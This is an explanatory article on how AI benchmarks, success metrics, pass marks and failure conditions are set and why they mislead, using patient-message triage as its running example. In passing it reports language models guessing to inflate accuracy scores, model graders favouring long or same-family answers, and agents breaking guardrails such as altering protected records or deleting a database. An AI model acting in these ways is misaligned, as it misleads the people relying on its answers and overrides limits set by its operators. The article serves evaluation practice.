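# Performance benchmarks and failure conditions for AI systems: how success metrics are set and why they can mislead

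## What metrics, benchmarks and failure conditions are for

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark consists of a fixed set of tasks, a grader that marks the answers and a metric that turns the marks into a number. People use benchmarks to compare AI systems, to track progress and, increasingly, to decide whether a system is fit to release. The word comes from land surveying. Surveyors cut a horizontal groove into a surface to support a levelling rod and measured heights from it, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings.

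Someone has to decide what a score permits. A pass mark is the score a system must reach before anyone may release or use it. A failure condition is a result or event, named in advance, that blocks a release or stops a system already in use. Companies and regulators can apply both at a release gate, a point a system can pass only if it meets the stated conditions.

People can rarely count the quality they care about. They have to make several choices to get from what they want to a final decision, and the number they use can be accurate even if one of those choices was bad.

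### The chain from goal to action

A clinic whose patients write in by text message may want software to pick out the urgent messages so that staff read them first. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this task, built from 1,569 messages, in which a model has to choose the more urgent of two. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests thirteen tools, including commercial language models, on 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes.

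The goal is the outcome the clinic wants, which is that patients in danger get help in time. The clinic may also want to reduce the workload of its overworked staff. Software can serve one of these aims at the expense of the other, so problems can start before anyone has measured anything.

To pursue the goal, the clinic needs to know how well the software recognises urgency. This ability is the construct, the quality the clinic wants to know about but can measure only indirectly. Coding ability and safety are also constructs. Constructs can be vague or contested. Gatto and colleagues point out that clinicians in different specialties, or in rural and urban practices, mean different things by "urgent", and they knew of no accepted scale for it outside emergency medicine. So they wrote one with a team of clinicians, with six levels ranging from needing emergency attention to needing no medical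 attention.

The next part is a set of tasks, in this case messages, which may not resemble those the software will receive in use. Basu and colleagues also had 41 scenarios scripted by physicians. Colloquialisms appeared in 59 per cent of the real messages but only 20 per cent of the scripted ones, while 8 per cent of the real messages described a hazard, compared with 66 per cent of the scripted ones. Tasks can also contain errors or be affected by contamination, which means that test questions or answers appear in a model's training data.

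A grader, which may be a test suite, a person or another model, must then decide which answers are right. In the Medicaid study, three physicians labelled every message without seeing the software's output. The majority label was used, and a senior physician decided the cases without a majority. Gatto and colleagues found labelling on that scale too costly. For all but 60 of their messages, a language model inferred the urgency from a clinician's reply, so a patient whom the clinician sent to the emergency department counted as level 1. Graders make mistakes, and a system may learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task.

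The metric is the rule that turns a system's observed behaviour into a number. The clinic could measure the share of all messages that the software judges correctly, the share of dangerous messages it catches, or the number of false alarms per thousand messages, and the choice can change whether the software passes or fails. Whichever metric it picks will be a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people or systems optimise for it.

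Evaluators then compare the score with a pass mark or a failure condition. Basu and colleagues set two targets before the test. A tool that sorted messages without a physician had to flag at least 80 per cent of the hazards and leave at least 80 per cent of the harmless messages unflagged. A tool used as a first screen, with a clinician checking whatever it flagged, only had to meet the target for hazards. They based the stricter standard on the trial of an eye-disease detector that US regulators had authorised to work without a doctor, though that trial's targets were slightly higher, at 85 and 82.5 per cent respectively. A pass mark can be too low or come from a setting where errors do less harm, and a test can be too small to show whether a system has met it.

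The last step is to act on the result. No tool or combination of tools met the target for working alone, and the best-balanced single tool reached about 59 per cent on both measures. Two arrangements met the target for screening, but one of them sent 729 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician and still missed 12 hazards. On that evidence, a clinic should not let any of these tools sort messages unsupervised, and it might reasonably ask whether a screen that forwards nearly three quarters of the inbox is worth having. Basu and colleagues did not measure clinicians' time. This step can fail too, because managers may ignore the result, or staff who face hundreds of alerts may stop reading them carefully.

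Much of what can go wrong before the pass mark comes under construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the construct that its makers say it measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow a refinement from the theory of psychological testing. On the view they adopt, validity belongs to the inference that someone draws from a score, and the test itself is neither valid nor invalid. They write this as

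M ∧ A → I

where the measurements M support an inference I only together with some assumptions A. Take the modest inference that a tool would do about as well on further messages of the same kind. It is enough that the test messages played no part in building the tool, that they are independent draws from the same source as the future ones, and that there are plenty of them. The inference that the tool recognises urgency in general, or that a clinic can safely leave it in charge of an inbox, needs further assumptions, and a larger sample does not supply them.

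### Three uses of a score

People use scores to compare systems, track progress and decide whether to release a system. For a comparison, the scores only have to rank the systems correctly. Tracking progress requires a test that stays the same from year to year and leaves room for improvement. For a release decision, the score must show whether the system is good enough, since even the best one available may not be.

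A benchmark can rank models correctly even when their scores on it don't carry over to new data. The clearest evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image classifiers. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models stayed almost the same, as Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate*. In Koyejo's terms, the old test was a good compass, because researchers could still use it to choose between two methods, but a poor certificate, because its scores didn't hold on the new test. If the pass mark had been 80 per cent, a model that scored 90 on the old test would have passed it and failed the new one.

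Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, reports a similar pattern in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on noisy web data chosen to match ImageNet only in size, and the designs ranked in the same order. He is less confident about language models. Developers train them on huge amounts of web text, some of it much closer to the test than the rest, so a worse model may score higher because more of its training text resembled the test. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can also change the order of the top models.

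A benchmark's difficulty also affects what it can be used for. MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, was used for some years to test new techniques. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that current methods reach about 99.87 per cent on it. The benchmark is now saturated, which means that leading systems score too high for it to separate them or track further progress. A firm that had to read digits of this kind could still use it as a check before release, because a score of 95 per cent would show that something was wrong with a new system. By contrast, if the best system solves 30 per cent of the problems on a very hard test and its nearest rival solves 20 per cent, the order is clear, but neither score is much help to a buyer whose own work is easier.

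Gatto and colleagues' benchmark has the same kind of limit. Head-to-head comparisons suit ordering an inbox, and they avoid the need to agree on a threshold for "urgent". But some message always ranks first, even when no patient is in danger, and if there are five emergencies, one of them still ranks fifth. A clinic deciding whether to phone a patient immediately needs to know how urgent that patient's message is on its own, and a good ranking score is weak evidence that the software can judge this.

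Misreading a score also harms different people depending on what the score is for. Koyejo revives an old distinction from programme evaluation between formative evaluation, which a team runs during development to improve the system, and summative evaluation, which judges at the end whether it works. A team that misreads a formative score wastes a training cycle pursuing a gain that wasn't real. If it misreads a summative score, it releases an unready system to users who had no part in the measurement. That is a good reason to accept rough scores during development and ask for much better evidence before release.

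### How benchmarks came to steer the field

Benchmarks in computing began as a way for buyers to compare machines. By 1976 the US government was using standard mock programs to assess computers before it bought them, according to Raji, Bender and colleagues in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. AI researchers adopted the practice later, because their main funder insisted on it.

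That funder was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which for decades had given a few elite laboratories large grants with few conditions and little means of checking progress. Koch and Peterson (2024) describe how this changed in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. In 1985 a programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed that teams working on speech recognition should compete for money by transcribing recordings new to their systems. Another manager, Charles Wayne, organised the first contest in 1987. The two entrants were a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical model from the firm BBN, a type of model that linguists had derided as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams were invited.

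Pallett (1987), *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, records the rules of that first contest. Each test set had 100 spoken sentences. Teams reported the share of words their system recognised and the share of sentences with every word right. Every sentence counted in the total, so a system could not gain by rejecting hard ones. The rules forbade tuning a system on the test material, but Pallett also recorded that in some cases the teams had adapted their grammars to the whole stock of sentences, including the test sentences. Contamination therefore dates back to the start of modern benchmarking. When speakers came to the laboratories in person, the systems got through three to five sentences in half an hour, a limitation that word accuracy does not measure.

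Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links the 1987 result to the "AI winter", a long slump in funding. Koch and Peterson, who interviewed 45 people from across the field's history, give a better documented account. They blame the slump on the limits of an earlier wave of rule-based commercial products and on years of inflated promises, and they say it made room for benchmarking to develop.

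The other turning point came in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network with eight layers, beat its rivals on ImageNet by a wide margin. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) calls this the widely acknowledged start of the shift to deep learning, which trains large networks with many layers and now dominates AI. Researchers learned from both episodes that they could use a shared test to decide between approaches when argument had failed. Koch and Peterson say that a record score gradually replaced theoretical novelty as what a paper needed to be accepted at the leading conferences.

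### Who relies on scores now

Developers run benchmarks throughout a model's development because the tests are quick and fairly cheap, and they quote the results when they sell the model. Hardt mentions chief executives who tell shareholders their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Branford and Kraft (2026) observe in *The Benchmark Trap* that journalists repeat such scores as evidence of how far AI has come.

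Buyers are warier of benchmarks. In interviews published by Hardy and colleagues in 2025 and summarised by Koyejo, everyone used benchmarks to compare models, but people in product and policy work often judged them inadequate for substantive decisions. A company with such doubts can run a pilot before it commits. A regulator seldom can, and developers optimise for whatever threshold it sets. Even so, the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in checking the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems and in identifying general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on draft guidance in early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

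### Why a failure condition is more than a low score

Many metrics are averages, in which good results offset bad ones. In the Medicaid study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted to put patient safety first, classified 1,828 of the 2,000 messages correctly, or 91 per cent, but caught only 3 of the 165 dangerous ones. A program that never flagged anything would have scored higher, with 1,835 correct, because most messages were harmless.

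If the clinic's only rule were a pass mark of 90 per cent correct, this tool would go into service. With a failure condition the clinic names a result it will not accept and the action that follows: if a tool misses more than one in five of the messages that physicians judge dangerous, it does not sort messages without a physician. Written out, the clinic releases the tool only if

S ≥ p, and none of F₁, …, Fₖ has occurred,

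where S is the score, p the pass mark and each F a failure condition. Extra points on S cannot cancel an F.

A condition of "no missed emergencies" would be too strict, because it would bar all thirteen tools in the study and might well bar the people who sort messages now. Even the most sensitive tool missed 5 of the 165 emergencies, and it did that well only by flagging 1,825 of the 2,000 messages. Before it sees the results, the clinic has to decide how many misses it can tolerate.

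A failure condition can also apply after release. The clinic might switch the tool off if a patient whose message it marked as routine is admitted to intensive care the same day, even if the tool had worked well for months. In other cases, a high score triggers the action. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. For instance, a developer with such a threshold for breaking into computer networks has to act when its model does well on a test of that skill.

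## How a success metric is chosen

Accuracy, the share of cases that a system gets right, misleads when the important cases are rare, because the score depends mostly on the common ones. A tool in the Medicaid study could therefore score well while missing nearly every dangerous message. Evaluators learn more by counting misses and false alarms separately.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose a system screens 10,000 cases for a disease, fraud or emergency, and 1 per cent of them are positive. It catches 90 of the 100 positives but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 negatives, which makes 495 false alarms. Statisticians call a table of the correct and incorrect results for each group a confusion matrix.

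| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Negative | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The same table yields four metrics:

- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of positives that the system flags: 90/100, or 90 per cent.
- Specificity is the share of negatives that it clears: 9,405/9,900, or 95 per cent.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 90/585, or about 15 per cent.
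- Accuracy is the share of all cases that it gets right: 9,495/10,000, or about 95 per cent.

A program that always answers "no" is 99 per cent accurate, four points more than the real system, but it detects no positive cases.

Which of the two is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a miss does r times as much harm as a false alarm, then, counting each false alarm as one unit of harm, the system does 10r + 495 units and the program that always says "no" does 100r. The system is therefore better when r is above 5.5. Accuracy counts both errors equally, which sets r at 1, and few people would accept that for a cancer screen. A spam filter may need an r below 1, because a false alarm hides a real message.

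Precision has a different weakness, because it depends on how common positives are. A screen with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity would have a precision of 97 per cent on the Medicaid study's scripted messages, 66 per cent of which were hazards, but 61 per cent on its real messages, 8 per cent of which were hazards. A buyer who sees only the 97 per cent figure will underestimate the share of alarms that are false in real use.

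Sensitivity and specificity don't shift with the mix of positive and negative cases in this way, but neither is useful alone, because a system can get perfect sensitivity by flagging every case or perfect specificity by clearing every case. Many systems score each case, and someone picks the cut-off above which a case is flagged. Lowering the cut-off catches more positives but also causes more false alarms.

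Some systems also state how confident they are. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by sorting answers into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps. Users need calibration to decide which outputs to check.

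Calibration doesn't guarantee that a system can tell one case from another. A program that gave each of the 10,000 cases a 1 per cent chance of being positive would be perfectly calibrated but useless. For this reason Rabanser and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a system can't improve its expected score by misstating its confidence. But this metric can also look good when events are rare. The useless program scores 0.0099, very close to a perfect 0, so a Brier score means little unless it is compared with the score of a constant guess.

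### One success or every success

Language models, and agents built from them to carry out tasks with software tools, often give different results when someone runs the same task twice. Evaluators therefore have to decide how repeated attempts count. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) traces the two main answers to work by Chen in 2021 and Yao and colleagues a few years later. The metric pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

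pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

With an 80 per cent success rate and five attempts, pass@5 is 99.97 per cent and pass^5 is 33 per cent.

Pass@k suits a product that can make several attempts and reliably recognise a correct one, such as a coding tool that runs a project's tests on five candidate patches or a theorem prover attached to a proof checker. Without such a check, the user has to find the right answer among the wrong ones, and pass@k overstates what the product offers. An agent that issues refunds or changes bookings needs pass^k, because each customer gets one attempt and the company wants every attempt to succeed. Pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, is a reasonable guide for a chatbot whose user can spot a bad reply and ask again.

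Current systems score much higher when a metric requires at least one success in three attempts (pass@3) than when it requires three (pass^3). *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical work in several stages, the model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54 per cent of one group of 48 tasks, and all three times on 31 per cent.

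That second figure is much higher than it would be if every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent. A pass@3 of 54 per cent would then imply a success rate of 23 per cent per attempt and a pass^3 of about 1 per cent. The model must have found some tasks easy and others nearly impossible, which an average success rate can't show. An agent that averages 80 per cent may succeed four times out of five on every task, or it may always succeed on four fifths of the tasks and always fail on the rest. In the second case, pass@5 and pass^5 are both 80 per cent, and the company can keep the agent away from the tasks it fails. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish these cases with a consistency score, (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks, which is 0.36 in the first case and 1 in the second.

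In practice, evaluators run each task N times, count C successes and estimate pass@k as

1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

The pass@k estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success. With three successes in ten runs and k = 5, the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 92 per cent. If all ten runs fail, it is zero for every k, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the true success rate may still be above zero. This sampling error matters more because many papers report only pass@1, often from a single run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*.

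Someone must also decide what counts as a success. *Claw-Eval* (2026) scores each attempt from 0 to 1 and counts 0.75 or above as a pass. Changing that threshold to 0.70 or 0.80 barely altered the ranking of models by pass^3. Raising it to 0.90 altered the ranking more, giving a rank correlation of 0.74 with the original ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

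A system that answers questions can also say "I don't know". Accuracy scoring gives this response zero points, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average, so a system that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes declines. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues, argues that this helps explain why language models still produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Developers use scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to choose the versions that guess.

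*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them, getting 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2 per cent, got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong. The older model therefore scored higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. When the instructions gave credit only for correct answers and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini stopped declining and scored slightly higher than o4-mini, at 21.8 per cent to 20.2. It had scored lower in the ordinary test because it declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

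The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen level of confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points. Multiplying by (1 − t) shows that this is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term pt appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves p > t. Answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds t. A threshold of 50 per cent needs a penalty of 1, 75 per cent needs 3 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 90 per cent needs 9. At t = 0 the penalty disappears and the rule is ordinary accuracy.

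With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini's ordinary test result becomes −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini's becomes −56.2. This puts the two models in the sensible order, but a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0 and beat them both. Because a system can avoid the penalty by not answering, evaluators also need to know how many questions it answered correctly.

Kalai and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric could lead a developer to reject a useful improvement. They had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. The questions did not include the scoring rules.

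| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 1 and the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score under a metric that penalizes errors. The choice of metric also changes how the models rank. Claude Opus 4.5 trails GPT-5 by 12 points on accuracy but scores slightly higher when errors are penalized.

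Penalizing wrong answers is an old practice that several national exams have used. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and be more cautious when they do. When they stated the penalty, the check improved scores at every level they tried. At a penalty of zero, the check instead picked the better of two answers, so that gain is not very surprising. They concede that ordinary marking is closer to real use in one respect, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers.

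Stating the rule doesn't guarantee good judgement either. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the penalty for an error. They would have scored higher by declining every question. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, the rule supplies an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. Researchers have begun to train models directly to make this estimate, as in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026).

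Benchmarks have only partly adopted such scoring. In mid-2025 Kalai's team looked at ten popular ones, including the programming benchmark SWE-bench and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give some, but under its marking guide an honest refusal could apparently score below an answer with factual errors.

Newer tests built around the problem do penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions, scored from −100 to 100, where 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that look up documents before they answer, deducts 4 points per error, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80 per cent. The products aren't given this rule, because the test aims to measure how they behave as sold.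 When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it reported a score that deducted 1 point per error.

The broader rankings have changed less. Artificial Analysis, the firm that produces AA-Omniscience, combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 per cent of the index and avoiding hallucination 5 per cent. The index also includes a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, in which models state their confidence but are scored only on whether their answers are right.

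The top model on AA-Omniscience depends on which measure is used. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April 2026, at 57 per cent, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17 per cent. By June, Artificial Analysis reported, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 per cent. This very small model presumably achieved that by declining to answer almost every question.

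### Tests, people and models as graders

All these metrics require a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, compare the options. A program can check a multiple-choice answer or run a test suite on a piece of code cheaply and with the same result each time. This works less well when many different answers are acceptable, and test suites sometimes reject correct code. Experts can judge open-ended work, but they are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use them to check a cheaper grader. Developers can also ask members of the public to choose between two answers. This shows which answer people prefer, but they may prefer the longer or more assertive one whether or not it is true.

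Language models can mark free text at a scale that people can't. Their marks carry over whatever biases the grading model has. A grader is itself a classifier, with its own sensitivity and specificity, so one can work out what its errors do to a score. If a system is right a share a of the time, and the grader passes a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the reported score is

s × a + f × (1 − a)

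When two systems are compared, the grader bias that matters most is the kind that favours one system's style. For example, two systems might each be right half the time, and the grader might pass 95 per cent of right answers, 5 per cent of short wrong answers and 20 per cent of long wrong answers. The system that writes short answers would then score 50 per cent and the one that writes long answers would score 57.5 per cent, although they are equally accurate. If the grader made the same errors with both systems, it would distort their scores but leave them equal.

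This bias is real, though the example's figures are invented. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that model graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. A model grader may also favour answers from its own family. In a test of office work, Artificial Analysis tries to limit this by drawing the grader for each judgement from panels of three, with one grader each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This spreads the bias across the three families but doesn't remove it. If each grader did favour its own family, models from those three companies would each benefit somewhat, and a model from a fourth company would not. In a test of long-document reading, the firm instead takes the majority verdict of three graders, so that two can overrule one. This helps unless the graders make the same mistake.

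Grader errors can be small in practice. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis improved the grading of several tests in its index, and scores rose slightly while the rankings stayed largely the same (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This suggests that the order of the models was sound, but the old and new graders could still share a bias. To find one, evaluators need people to mark a sample of answers without knowing which system wrote them, and then to compare the grader's errors for each system separately. In the example above, the grader would grade 91 per cent of all answers correctly, but 95 per cent for one system and 87.5 per cent for the other.

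### What averages and composite indices hide

An average can hide a group of cases on which a system fails completely. GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 54 per cent on the 48 tasks that *DMAIC-Bench* labels "go" and zero on 18 tasks labelled "divert". Pooling the two groups gives 39 per cent, which suggests mediocre performance but describes neither group. An average can also hide poor performance for some users. If a speech recogniser gets 99 per cent of words right for nine tenths of its users and 60 per cent for the other tenth, its average is 95 per cent, and a company that checks only the average will release it.

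Severe but rare errors disappear even more easily. Rabanser and colleagues give each rule that an agent breaks a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and define safety as

1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of violations)

An agent that breaks a minor rule on 4 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a violation of the highest severity, such as deleting a database, on 1 per cent. Most companies would much prefer the first. The scale treats the worst violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, so no average based on it can show how much worse the second agent is. Partly for this reason, safety is left out of the overall reliability score and treated as a constraint that good results elsewhere can't offset.

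Composite indices add another layer of averaging. The Intelligence Index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. One of its tests, a set of 657 office software tasks, scores a task as zero if the model breaks a guardrail, for example by changing a record it was supposed to leave alone. The rule is strict for each task, but the test makes up 5 per cent of the index. A model that broke a guardrail on every task would therefore lose at most 5 points out of 100, and could make up for that loss with a higher coding score.

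The weights can also determine which model ranks first. Suppose one model scores 80 on coding and 60 on knowledge work, while another scores 65 and 72. With equal weights, the first leads 70 to 68.5. If knowledge work counts for 60 per cent, the second leads 69.2 to 68. Even equal weights imply that the two skills matter equally to whoever reads the index, which is seldom true of a particular buyer.

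Weights can have a rationale that users can dispute. Artificial Analysis weights the abilities in its indices of professional work, such as finance or medicine, by how often each comes up in the job, according to its *能力指数の方法論* (a Japanese guide to these indices). A finance firm might object that frequency is a poor measure of importance, since an accountant rarely has to spot a fraud but badly needs to when one occurs.

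An index also changes meaning when its makers replace the tests. Version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index replaced three older tests with a new set, and the top score fell from 73 to 50, as The Decoder reported. The models had not got worse, but a company that required a score of 60 would have found that none of them passed any more.

### The case for a single number

People still have good reasons to want one number. Someone choosing between two systems must eventually rank them, and if the metrics disagree and no one has openly set weights, that person will weigh them privately. A team with a dozen metrics and no agreed weights can also wait for the results and then advertise the metric on which its product leads. Artificial Analysis says its index has limitations but is still the most useful summary for comparing language models.

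The best evidence for such summaries comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They took 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks and supposed that each model m has a single capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, so that

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The method can place two models on one scale even if nobody gave them the same test, and it can track progress for years after individual benchmarks saturate.

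Ho and colleagues tested whether the combined capability number was informative beyond the benchmarks that produced it by using it to predict models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. The combined number accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare, the median was 62 per cent. Six did better than the combined number, but each of those comparisons covered at most 13 models. Abilities evidently largely rise together, and a summary of many tests is usually a better guide to a new task than one test picked at random.

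In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a benchmark of real programming problems than its capability number predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a test involving images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The capability number also doesn't always reflect reliability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy. A firm that wants an agent to maintain its software could sensibly use the single number to draw up a shortlist, but to choose from that list it would need the coding results and a pass^k score on its own tasks.

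## How a pass mark is set and how many tests it takes to apply it

Someone has to decide what score on a metric is good enough and run enough tests to know whether a system reached it. Five hundred tasks are plenty to distinguish a system that succeeds 60 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but far too few to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses.

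### Where pass marks come from

When errors do little harm and are easy to see, a team can start from what users expect. GitLab's *AI Evaluation Guidelines*, the software company's instructions for testing its AI features, give two examples: at least 85 per cent of explanations should be technically correct, and 95 per cent of responses should arrive within three seconds. GitLab sometimes waits for feedback before it sets a threshold. A clinic could hardly wait for feedback on software that sorts patients' messages, because patients can't see when it has sorted their messages wrongly, and the first sign of an error might be a death.

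Human performance is a natural standard for a system that takes over people's work, but someone has to choose which people. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, compares its crash rate with that of all drivers in the areas it serves, to measure the change from the present state of the roads. It has also used stricter standards, including people who drive the newest cars and a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the hazard. A self-driving system could beat the average driver and still do worse than a sober, attentive one. Human performance also changes over time. US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, according to Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND.

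A team replacing an older system may only need to show that the new one isn't much worse, since it may be cheaper or faster. The team then sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance it would accept.

A pass mark can also be based on a tolerable rate of harm. If a service handles a million requests a day and its owner will accept ten serious errors a day, the system must succeed on 99.999 per cent of requests, which engineers call "five nines". *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out how much small differences in reliability matter at scale. At 99.9 per cent, the same service would make 1,000 errors a day.

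### From the cost of errors to a cut-off

The relative cost of misses and false alarms can also settle the matter, and it does so in two places. The first is inside the system. Suppose the software estimates a probability p that a message is dangerous, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the message costs (1 − p) × C(false alarm) on average, and clearing it costs p × C(miss). Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

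p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5 per cent. A nurse at the clinic should then read a message that the software rates as 94 per cent likely to be harmless, because the remaining 6 per cent chance of danger is above the cut-off. Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers follows the same rule, with the chosen confidence level t as the cut-off. The rule only works if the probabilities are calibrated. If one in ten of the messages rated as 3 per cent likely to be dangerous is in fact dangerous, the clinic will clear messages it ought to read.

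Unlike the 5 per cent cut-off, which applies to each message, a pass mark applies to the whole system with its cut-off already in place. The same harm values can be used to set it. The screening system in the earlier example missed 10 positives among 10,000 cases and raised 495 false alarms. At 19 units of harm per miss and 1 per false alarm, its total is 190 + 495 = 685 units. Flagging nothing would do 1,900 units of harm and flagging everything would do 9,900, so the system beats both. But suppose the staff who do the job now miss 20 positives and raise only 100 false alarms. Their total is 480 units, so the system would fail if it had to match them, even though it catches more positives.

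People seldom agree on exactly how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. It often helps to work out where the decision would change, which in this example is the point where one miss is as bad as 39.5 false alarms. The clinic then only has to judge whether a miss is worse than that.

### Why a score of 80 may not meet a pass mark of 80

A system's score depends partly on which tasks happened to be in the test. If the tasks are independent, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is

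SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the share of tasks the system got right and n is the number of tasks. A score of 80 per cent on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from 76.5 to 83.5. A system whose true success rate is only 78 per cent has about a 15 per cent chance of scoring 80 or better.

Evaluators who want evidence that a system is good enough should therefore compare the lower end of the interval with the pass mark. If the pass mark is 80 per cent, a system then needs to get 417 out of 500 tasks right, or 83.4 per cent, but only about 81.1 per cent on a test of 5,000 tasks. This protects users, but it also fails some systems that are good enough. A system with a true success rate of 85 per cent would fail the 500-task test about one time in seven. The developer can reduce that risk by paying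 for a larger test. When the metric is a rate of harm, the upper end of the interval has to fall below the limit.

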